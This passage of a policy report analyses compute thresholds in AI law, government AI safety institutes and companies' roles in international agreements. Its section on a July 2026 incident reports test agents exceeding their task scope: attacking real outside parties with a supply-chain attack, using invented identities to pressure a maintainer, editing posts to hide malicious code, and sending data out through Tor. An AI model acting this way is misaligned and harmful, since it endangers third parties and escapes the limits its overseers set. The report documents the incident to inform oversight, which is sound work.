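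One argument for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities. Neither step is certain. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a rule based on a chain of proxies can easily fail to serve its purpose. A company may also avoid the rule by stopping a training run just below the threshold.

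### Algorithmic progress

The strongest objection to a fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, by improving model design, training methods and data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that these improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, uses an estimate of about a threefold gain a year in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It adds that more recent data suggest a much faster rate.

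At these rates, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023 would now take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because three years of threefold annual progress reduce the requirement by a factor of 27. MIRI puts the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars, so the training run would cost roughly $4 million, compared with about $100 million in 2023.

| Rate of progress | Compute needed in late 2026 | Approximate cost |
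|---|---|---|
| Twofold every nine months | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6 million |
| Threefold a year | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4 million |
| Tenfold a year, to illustrate a much faster rate | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | $100,000 |

These figures are rough. The comparison is with a hypothetical model, since no known model of 2023 used 10²⁶ FLOP, and progress may have been faster for some abilities than for others. The costs also leave out salaries and failed experiments. But real models show a similar pattern. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, although GPT-4 probably used at least four times as much compute.

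This matters most for dangers that have yet to appear. Suppose that in 2027 a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can guide an amateur through making a weapon. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, someone could train an equally capable model in 2030 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the American thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their approach relied on advanced models remaining expensive. If millions of people could make them, they wrote, governments might have to focus on how people use the models and on defending against dangerous uses.

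The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it automatically based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Miotti also expects the thresholds in the proposed treaty to fall, and governments would review them in Geneva at least once a year.

Others want to raise the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes 10²⁶ as a standard that should rise over time so that it affects only a few leading systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend the EU move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

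The disagreement comes from the two meanings of "frontier". A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models has to rise because the largest training runs keep growing. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall because reaching that level takes less and less compute. A single number cannot do both, and a fixed one gradually gets worse at each, as it covers a growing number of ordinary models and misses a growing number of capable ones.

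### Distillation and longer answers

Distillation creates a second gap, because a small model can acquire many of a larger one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a company uses a trillion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of training text. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this requires 2 × 10¹² × 10¹², or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if regulators count both steps, the total is about 2% of the 10²⁶ FLOP that may have been used to train the large model.

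Legislators could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but then the rules would cover thousands of harmless models made by distillation. New York tried a narrower solution. The National Law Review reported that the state's law would cover distilled models if their capabilities were similar to the larger model's. That requires a test of capability, which compute thresholds are supposed to make unnecessary. Legislators adopted California's description of covered models in the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

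A third problem is that models can now perform better by using more computation to produce an answer. A trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write a thousand tokens. If it generates a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses about a thousand times as much, and may correctly answer a question it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases. A developer can therefore train a smaller model that stays below the threshold and recover some of the lost performance by having it generate more reasoning tokens.

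This gap is less serious than the first two in one respect, because producing long answers also takes chips. An attacker who wants to run thousands of copies of a model for weeks has to find or rent the hardware. A rule for large computing clusters, like the one in Biden's order, applies whether the customer is training a model or using one. But an attacker may need only one good answer, which a much smaller cluster can produce.

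Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from use. A model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, so a developer may use a lot of compute to generate answers. The simple formula leaves out this compute, but EU and California law count it towards the total. MIRI's draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the base model is finished.

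### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these objections but reply that a threshold only selects models for a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats compute as an initial measure. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer still has to test it and report the results, but this costs little compared with a $100 million training run.

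This is a good answer to the complaint that compute does not measure danger. Doctors similarly use cheap screening tests to decide which patients to send for expensive ones. But a screening test that misses sick patients needs a backup, and so does a compute threshold. The EU's backup is the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. American state laws that define a frontier model by compute alone have no equivalent way to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

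The reply works for duties to report, test or keep records, where a mistake wastes some time and money, but not for a ban. Miotti's treaty would make any run above 10²⁴ FLOP illegal whatever the model can do, so there would be no second stage to correct the threshold's mistakes. Supporters of a cap need to argue separately that the possible harm is great enough to justify forbidding many safe models along with the dangerous ones.

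Compute thresholds also need regular adjustment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two leading writers on the subject, would consider revising them as often as every couple of months. A national agency might be able to revise them that often, but more than a hundred governments acting together probably could not.

### Thresholds in law

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had set the first legal compute threshold for AI models. In its final days, the Biden administration had also used 10²⁶ FLOP in new export rules, the AI Diffusion Framework, but the Trump administration abandoned them that May. The federal scheme of June 2026 selects models by a secret test of hacking ability rather than by compute.

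The threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. These laws cover foundation models trained with more compute than that, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law on 27 March, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July.

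| Jurisdiction | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California | 10²⁶ | Published safety information; more for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Similar to California, with some additions | Takes effect in January 2027 |
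| Illinois | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed in July 2026 |
| South Korea | 10²⁶, with further conditions | Duties to assess and manage risks | In force since January 2026 |
| United States, federal | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The changes to New York's RAISE Act show what companies and legislators were arguing about. The original bill combined 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. The final law measures developer size by revenue instead, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small businesses, but a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet could train one of the largest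 models in the world and escape the heavier duties.

Illinois went furthest on enforcement. It was the first state to require developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). As in the other two states, developers that cross the compute threshold do not need permission to train or release a model.

The laws have had some effect on how companies organise their safety work. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by legal compute thresholds, but says it will keep using its older Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on those thresholds, to manage the most serious risks. This fits the idea of a threshold as a filter, since crossing it triggers certain legal duties and the company still uses its own tests to judge how dangerous the model is.

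More models will exceed these thresholds each year. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. To forecast later numbers, they projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that amount among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Middle estimate |
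|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 103–306 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45–148 | 81 |

These are totals of all models released, and some will come from companies that do not offer them in Europe or America. But an office that expected to supervise a handful of models could still end up with a hundred. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and applies to every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would cover about 14 to 16 models a year, a far more manageable number. But the rules would stop applying to older models as the frontier advanced, even if nobody had made those models any safer.

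### Caps in recent treaty drafts

Recent treaty drafts have kept the low thresholds of 2023. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds* explains the thresholds in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors could monitor and pause them. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the agreement would let people keep using existing models, including those above the limit.

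MIRI does not think that today's models are dangerous in the relevant sense, and it admits that nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible response is to brake hard. The comparison persuades only people who already believe the danger is real, since a cap this low would also prevent many useful models. MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low would waste much of the value of AI.

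The agreement addresses algorithmic progress more thoroughly than the 2023 drafts do, because it would restrict research into better algorithms as well as training. Inspectors might allow only methods that existed before the agreement took effect. This would keep a fixed cap effective for longer, but it has the serious drawback that governments would have to police what researchers study and publish. One of the main attractions of regulating compute was that officials could count chips without having to do this.

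Another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would treat anyone who exceeds its compute limits without permission as trying to create superintelligence. A developer's stated goal would not matter, whereas it might have under Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog.

All of these treaties need a way to catch cheating, and low caps make that harder. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a huge data centre, but MIRI calculates that 16 advanced chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and concedes that governments probably could not reliably detect clusters that small. Even at the higher thresholds in today's laws, Ansari finds that regulators rely on the figures companies report, and that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

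Chips that count their own operations could eventually provide one. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take roughly 10²² to 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the time the chips were common. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last that long, but if a government waits for perfect meters, the training runs it wanted to measure may by then use too little compute to be noticed.

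## Technical institutes inside government

A regulator that cannot check a company's figures for training compute will find it even harder to check the company's claims about what its model can do. Checking those claims requires people who know how to test models, computers to run the tests, and access to the models. The international designs before 2023 often gave an agency the right to inspect, but seldom explained where it would get any of these. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed relying on national intelligence services, while Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected weaker countries to lack the skill to keep up. In 2023 governments began to address this need by creating AI safety institutes, state bodies whose own technical staff evaluate advanced models.

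### Government measurement before ChatGPT

The main precursor is a proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at Cambridge University and Anthropic respectively. They thought AI kept surprising governments because officials had no regular information about it. Governments track inflation to manage the economy, but for AI they mostly relied on occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow. Face recognition and deepfake videos had caught them unprepared, even though researchers had been working on the underlying technology for well over a decade.

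Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both the AI products already in use and the progress of research. Officials might test whether a product works equally well for different groups of people. They could track research through published papers, scores on standard tests, and the amount of compute that developers use. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that a language model's potential for benefit and harm is related to the compute used to develop it, so watching the largest users would show early who was likely to build the most capable systems. Repeating the measurements would reveal trends. If AI for attacking computers was improving faster than AI for defending them, for example, a government could put more money into defence.

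Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this measurement themselves, so that officials could choose what to measure and the state would gain experts who could also advise other departments. Outside researchers could do some of the work, but if governments did nothing, companies would probably pay for measurements that suited their own interests. Whittlestone and Clark also warned that an official body could fail by producing information that never reached the people making decisions. They suggested starting with small pilot projects requested by a particular department.

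A footnote limits governments to analysing "what is commercially available" and seeking no more information than "a standard customer could expect to get". Elsewhere the paper allows one exception, for companies and governments to share confidential information about emerging security threats. The limit made sense for face recognition, which officials could buy and test, but it also meant that governments would usually get a new product no earlier than everyone else.

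Their model for state measurement was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several companies' face-analysis products worked less reliably for some genders and skin types than for others. NIST then tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems in 2019, found significant differences between demographic groups, and published 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. So a government laboratory could already examine private AI products on a large scale. But most uses of a general-purpose model cannot be marked right or wrong the way face recognition can when the tester knows who is in each photograph.

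Also in 2021, the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix asked what new institutions for AI governance would need. Kaushik (2021) summarises Stix's answer in *Foundations for the future*. An institution might coordinate other groups, analyse information, develop policies, or investigate whether companies and governments follow the rules. Stix thought it might need its own computing power, data and test facilities, and that its founders would have to choose between calling on outside experts and employing a team. This guide for people setting up institutions was more practical than most international designs, but it did not describe a laboratory for testing unreleased models.

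### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government's April 2023 announcement, presented the Foundation Model Taskforce mainly as a way to build national AI capabilities and get businesses and public services to use AI. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines, and planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and public procurement. It valued safety partly because people would not adopt systems they did not trust. Britain did not originally plan the taskforce as a testing body, and the announcement did not mention testing companies' models.

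The priorities had changed by June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named a chair and made safety research a key task before the Bletchley summit. Leading companies had promised early or priority access to their models, partly to help the taskforce develop better tests.

Hogarth found that the responsible department, with about 1,500 civil servants, employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Within 11 weeks, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had hired people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profits. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, recruitment was the hardest part because AI companies offered much higher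 pay, more prestige and better opportunities to learn.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published at the time of the summit, announced that the taskforce's research team would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The department kept the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services.

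The first evaluations would cover four areas:

- abilities that people could misuse, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or making copies of itself.

The government gave two main reasons for testing models itself. First, companies tested their own models to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, national security tests require secret knowledge. A company can hire a chemist to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents is correct, but it cannot learn everything a government knows about real weapons programmes.

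In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government also promised AISI priority access to a new supercomputer in Bristol, part of a £300 million national network. Testers need such machines to fine-tune models or study their internal workings, which takes much more computation than asking a chatbot questions.

The institute thus resembled the 2021 proposal in some ways and went well beyond it in others.

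| | Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | British institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI products in use and published research | The most advanced models, plus narrow AI with high potential for harm |
| Access | What an ordinary customer gets, with possible exceptions for security threats | Priority access to companies' models, including unreleased ones |
| Harms | Mainly bias, unreliable products and surveillance, with some attention to security | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control |
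| Staff | Government teams, with outside researchers doing part of the work | Government researchers, outside partners and possibly staff on loan from companies |
| Computing power | Officials track how much developers use | The institute gets its own share of national supercomputers |
| Use of the results | Policy, research funding, public rankings and checks on whether products obey the law | Advice to governments and companies; no certificates of safety and no say over releases |

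The largest difference is access. OpenAI had the finished GPT-4 model for seven months before releasing it, and an ordinary customer could not have tested it during that time. Customers also get the model only with its safeguards in place.

Under Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, by contrast, governments could have used the results to check whether products complied with regulation. The British government said that its institute "is not a regulator". It claimed less authority over companies than the proposal would have given governments, although it asked companies for much more.

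The foreword to the founding paper called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise. Whittlestone and Clark had made the argument about surprise in 2021, with examples mostly from other kinds of AI. Large language models made it more urgent and gave governments a reason to examine products before they went on sale. Whittlestone and Clark also thanked Matt Clifford for discussions or feedback, and two years later he advised the prime minister on setting up the taskforce. At least one person involved therefore knew the idea, though this doesn't prove that the paper inspired the taskforce.

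AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, has grown from 23 technical researchers in early 2024 to more than 100, and has £66 million a year. In 2023 the government promised to fund the institute for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

### What the international designs left to governments

None of the best-known international designs of 2023 proposed a testing institute inside a national government. Ho and colleagues came closest on the technical side with their AI Safety Project, but it would have been an international laboratory. They mentioned the British taskforce only in passing. Trager and colleagues relied on national regulators but did not explain how those regulators would recruit people able to test a frontier model.

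The idea of a technical institute inside government came from governments. It already existed in AI governance, and states had been measuring technology for even longer, as NIST's tests show. Governments added a permanent staff that tests general-purpose models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed.

International cooperation then grew out of the national bodies. The United States founded an institute within NIST in November 2023, and Japan founded one in February 2024. In April the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would cooperate on tests, standards and research. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced a similar partnership with Canada and a plan for a wider network, which would divide up the work and make it easier for companies to deal with several countries. At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to form such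 a network.

The members differ greatly in scale. The figures below give only a rough idea of the differences because they come from different years and cover different things.

| Member | Institute began | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million in March 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 people |
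| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Plans for at least 30 people |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or instructions, so a common method would help governments trust each other's tests. However, the members have not agreed on a minimum test that every model must pass, and the network has no authority over companies or states.

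Most countries are not members. Kenya is the only African member, and China does not belong, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration. People in the excluded countries use many of the same models and face the same dangers, but their governments have no part in choosing what to test. In its founding paper, the UK government offered to share results with other countries where companies deploy the models, if it could do so safely. That condition is reasonable, but governments are least likely to share the results that matter most for security.

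States outside the network do get some benefit. The British institute has published Inspect, its software for running tests, for anyone to use. It also provides the staff who support Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which any government can read. A state with a few trained people could use Inspect to test models already for sale, much as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, but it would learn about a dangerous ability only after its own citizens could use it. Being able to start work quickly and keep secrets is a good reason to keep the network small, but it does little for the states left outside.

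### From safety to security

Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this to mean it would no longer work on algorithmic bias, one of its original subjects and one of the main examples in the 2021 proposal.

The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It still studies loss of control over AI and effects on society. In one study, training language models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate. In another, nearly a tenth of people in Britain used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week. The institute has also continued under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak founded it, Keir Starmer's government renamed it, and in July 2026 Andy Burnham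 moved it into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

A change of government had more effect in the United States, where the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was also meant to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. That role is hard to reconcile with independent testing, because a body that promotes an industry abroad has a reason to play down faults in that industry's products.

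Testing nevertheless expanded, and in May 2026 the centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. These are better conditions than ARC had when it tested GPT-4.

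The centre has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 2021 approach still works well for models with public weights because testers do not need the developer's permission, although they usually cannot start until the weights are released.

The centre then lost influence within its own government. The executive order of June 2026 assigned the NSA to decide which models the new testing framework covers. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, published a week after the order, that the White House was reining in the centre as concerns about national security grew. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's officials to the White House.

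That month the centre also got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name reflects President Trump's wish that people say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and doesn't mean that the centre now tests systems far beyond human ability. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's wording during a nationwide halt to air travel. The description of the centre's role in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as before. Technical work also continues, with NIST taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

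The network, which Britain coordinates, changed its name in December 2025, as its two largest members had already done. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes what the members can agree on, since governments that disagree about which risks deserve attention may still want reliable ways to measure them.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted a close connection between the people who measure AI and the people who make policy. Ministers are more likely to use results from a body they control, but the American experience shows that they can also change its mission or give its work to another agency. A law that fixed the centre's duties and budget would protect it better, although it would make the centre slower to adapt.

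### Access without authority

The British institute can't stop a release or force a company to hand over a model. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that many AI companies had not given it their most advanced models before deployment, despite the promises made at Bletchley. A month later AISI reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, but its only example was one unnamed frontier model that it had tested before deployment. Access has improved since then, and the July 2026 exercise described below compared seven models, but access still depends on the companies' consent.

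Tests can change a product even when they have no legal force. In one model, the institute found several serious weaknesses that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and they were gone by the time the model went on sale. IBM updated its face-analysis software after Buolamwini and Gebru published their results. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since the institute offers free testing by specialists, some with security clearances. They may also reveal more to a research body than to a regulator that could fine them.

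This works best when a fault is easy to fix. If the only remedy were to delay a model six months, the company would lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors, and the institute could only advise the delay. The founding paper addressed part of this problem in advance by stating that the institute would not certify any system as safe. That prevents a company from using the institute's name as a seal of approval, but it also leaves the public unsure what a completed test means.

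The EU has taken a different approach by giving its AI Office, which belongs to the same network, legal powers over companies. The office can demand documents, evaluate models and require changes, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. In principle, it therefore does not need companies' consent. But it still needs staff who can tell whether a company's documents are accurate, and Britain has spent three years acquiring those skills.

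The US Commerce Department has both the skill to test AI models and the authority to restrict them, but in different offices. The department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, while its testing centre at NIST has no such power. A system in which published test results led to a decision under published rules would be easier to defend than either voluntary testing or an unexplained order.

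### Testers from the companies they test

Many of the AI Security Institute's staff come from the industry. It lists a vice-chair who led the governance team at OpenAI and a research director who was a scientist at Google DeepMind. The founding paper also suggested that companies could lend it staff. Staff who come from a company may share its assumptions about which risks matter, and those who hope to return may be reluctant to embarrass it.

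In 2023, the alternative to a technical institute was a department with one expert. Few people outside the leading companies had worked on frontier models, and a tester who doesn't understand how developers build and use them will miss things. Two decades of testing medical devices would be poor preparation for drawing out a language model's hidden abilities.

Hogarth, an investor in technology companies, agreed to sell personal holdings in firms that build foundation models or safety tools for them. The department's usual rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving government applied to the taskforce's appointments. Such rules deal with money and job offers better than with habits of thought. Publishing methods and results helps more, because critics can then look for tests that the institute should have run and didn't, but some of its most important findings concern weapons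 and will stay secret.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent must complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

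In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other programs rely on. An agent running Mythos 5 submitted such code to a public software project, researched the project's maintainers, and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

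The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But some of the agents' attempts failed only because people were careful. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, in 35 attempts. The overall rate of 10 in 122 therefore understates how common the behaviour was for Mythos 5. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, so the one-in-five rate doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

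The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. The staff had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Security monitoring caught the problem on 28 July, when data left the system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

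Mistakes in the instructions do not fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it also broke out of the intended limits in some runs where the instructions were correct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence against a model even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

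The incident supports the case for giving governments deep access. An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because the models on sale had their filters on. The test revealed a danger that the developers' customers and competitors needed to know about. But the incident also shows that a testing institute can put the public at risk. Although the institute's mission was to minimise surprise, its staff did not expect behaviour this serious and were still using safety arrangements designed for weaker models. They have since promised to justify any internet access in advance, monitor agents in real time and check that every task has a permitted solution. By October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring.

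Smaller institutes will struggle to take these precautions. Japan's has about 23 people in total, and even Britain's, which has more than 100 technical staff, missed the problem for three days. Sharing secure test facilities across the network would help, but each government would have to trust the host with models and methods it would rather keep in its own country.

No outside authority was responsible for inspecting the British institute's tests. The institute disclosed the incident itself and planned an independent review by METR, which has expertise in this kind of testing. Because few people can do this work, even the outside reviewer had earlier ties to the institute. METR was one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023, when it was still part of ARC, and ARC's co-founder Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

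## AI companies as parties to international arrangements

Britain's institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. In 2023 governments began to seek such cooperation publicly by having companies make promises at the White House and at international summits. Some writers wanted companies to go further and sign AI agreements alongside states, or to fund and obey a new global body. All of these ideas include companies as participants, but they differ greatly in what a company gives up.

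### Four roles for a company

A company is a subject of national law when states agree on a rule and each writes it into its own law, which the company must obey. An adviser supplies knowledge without making any commitments. A signatory of a political commitment makes a public promise that is usually not legally binding. A member belongs to an international organisation itself, has duties such as paying fees or accepting decisions, and sometimes has a vote.

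| Role | What happens if the company misbehaves | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of national law | The state can fine it or stop its business | Airlines, under national laws that follow ICAO standards |
| Adviser | Nothing, since it has promised nothing | Industry experts on the technical panel of the ozone treaty |
| Signatory | Mostly bad publicity | Social media companies that signed the Christchurch Call |
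| Member | Whatever the organisation's rules allow, such as expulsion | Vaccine makers with seats on the board of Gavi |

A company can have several roles at once. OpenAI has signed political commitments, for example, and EU law also applies to it.

### Why companies do not sign treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states. International organisations can also make treaties, but companies ordinarily cannot. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1952, after Iran nationalised its oil industry. Britain argued that Iran's 1933 agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was partly a treaty because the League of Nations had helped bring it about. The judges held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, so they could not hear the case.

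States can still use a treaty to create a body that deals with companies directly. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore the international seabed for minerals must find a member state to sponsor it and then sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The authority can suspend or end the contract if the company seriously violates it. A similar contract could give an AI company enforceable international duties without treating it as a state. The seabed system has a gap, though. In 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold contracts with the authority, applied for permission to mine from the United States, which never joined the convention.

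Businesses can also vote on international rules. Since 1919 each country in the International Labour Organization has sent four delegates, two for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers, who vote separately on new labour treaties. Employers therefore help to write the treaties, but only governments can ratify them, and a treaty binds only the states that do.

A signature on a political commitment is much weaker, but the law sometimes gives it force. Starting in 2000, American companies could promise to follow European privacy principles and in return receive personal data from Europe. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, brought dozens of cases against those that falsely claimed to be taking part. This worked because companies got something valuable for signing and officials could check whether their claims were true.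 It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "invest in cybersecurity".

### Earlier agreements between companies and states

Companies were signing international declarations on technology years before 2023. In November 2018, French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine principles such as protecting elections and stopping the spread of malicious software. More than 50 states and well over 100 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook, supported it at the start. China and Russia did not join, and the United States joined only in 2021. The principles were broad, and nobody checked whether the supporters followed them.

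The Christchurch Call of May 2019 was more specific. Two months earlier, a gunman had killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, persuaded 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies to sign. The text has one list of duties for governments, one for companies, and one for both together. Companies promised, for example, to reduce the risk that terrorists would use live video and to review algorithms that might lead users to extremist material.

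Companies got faster at dealing with such videos. When a gunman broadcast a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, Amazon's video service Twitch cut off the stream within two minutes of the first shots, whereas the Christchurch broadcast had lasted 17 minutes. But a copy drew millions of views on another site. Any agreement on AI safety that leaves out some developers has the same weakness.

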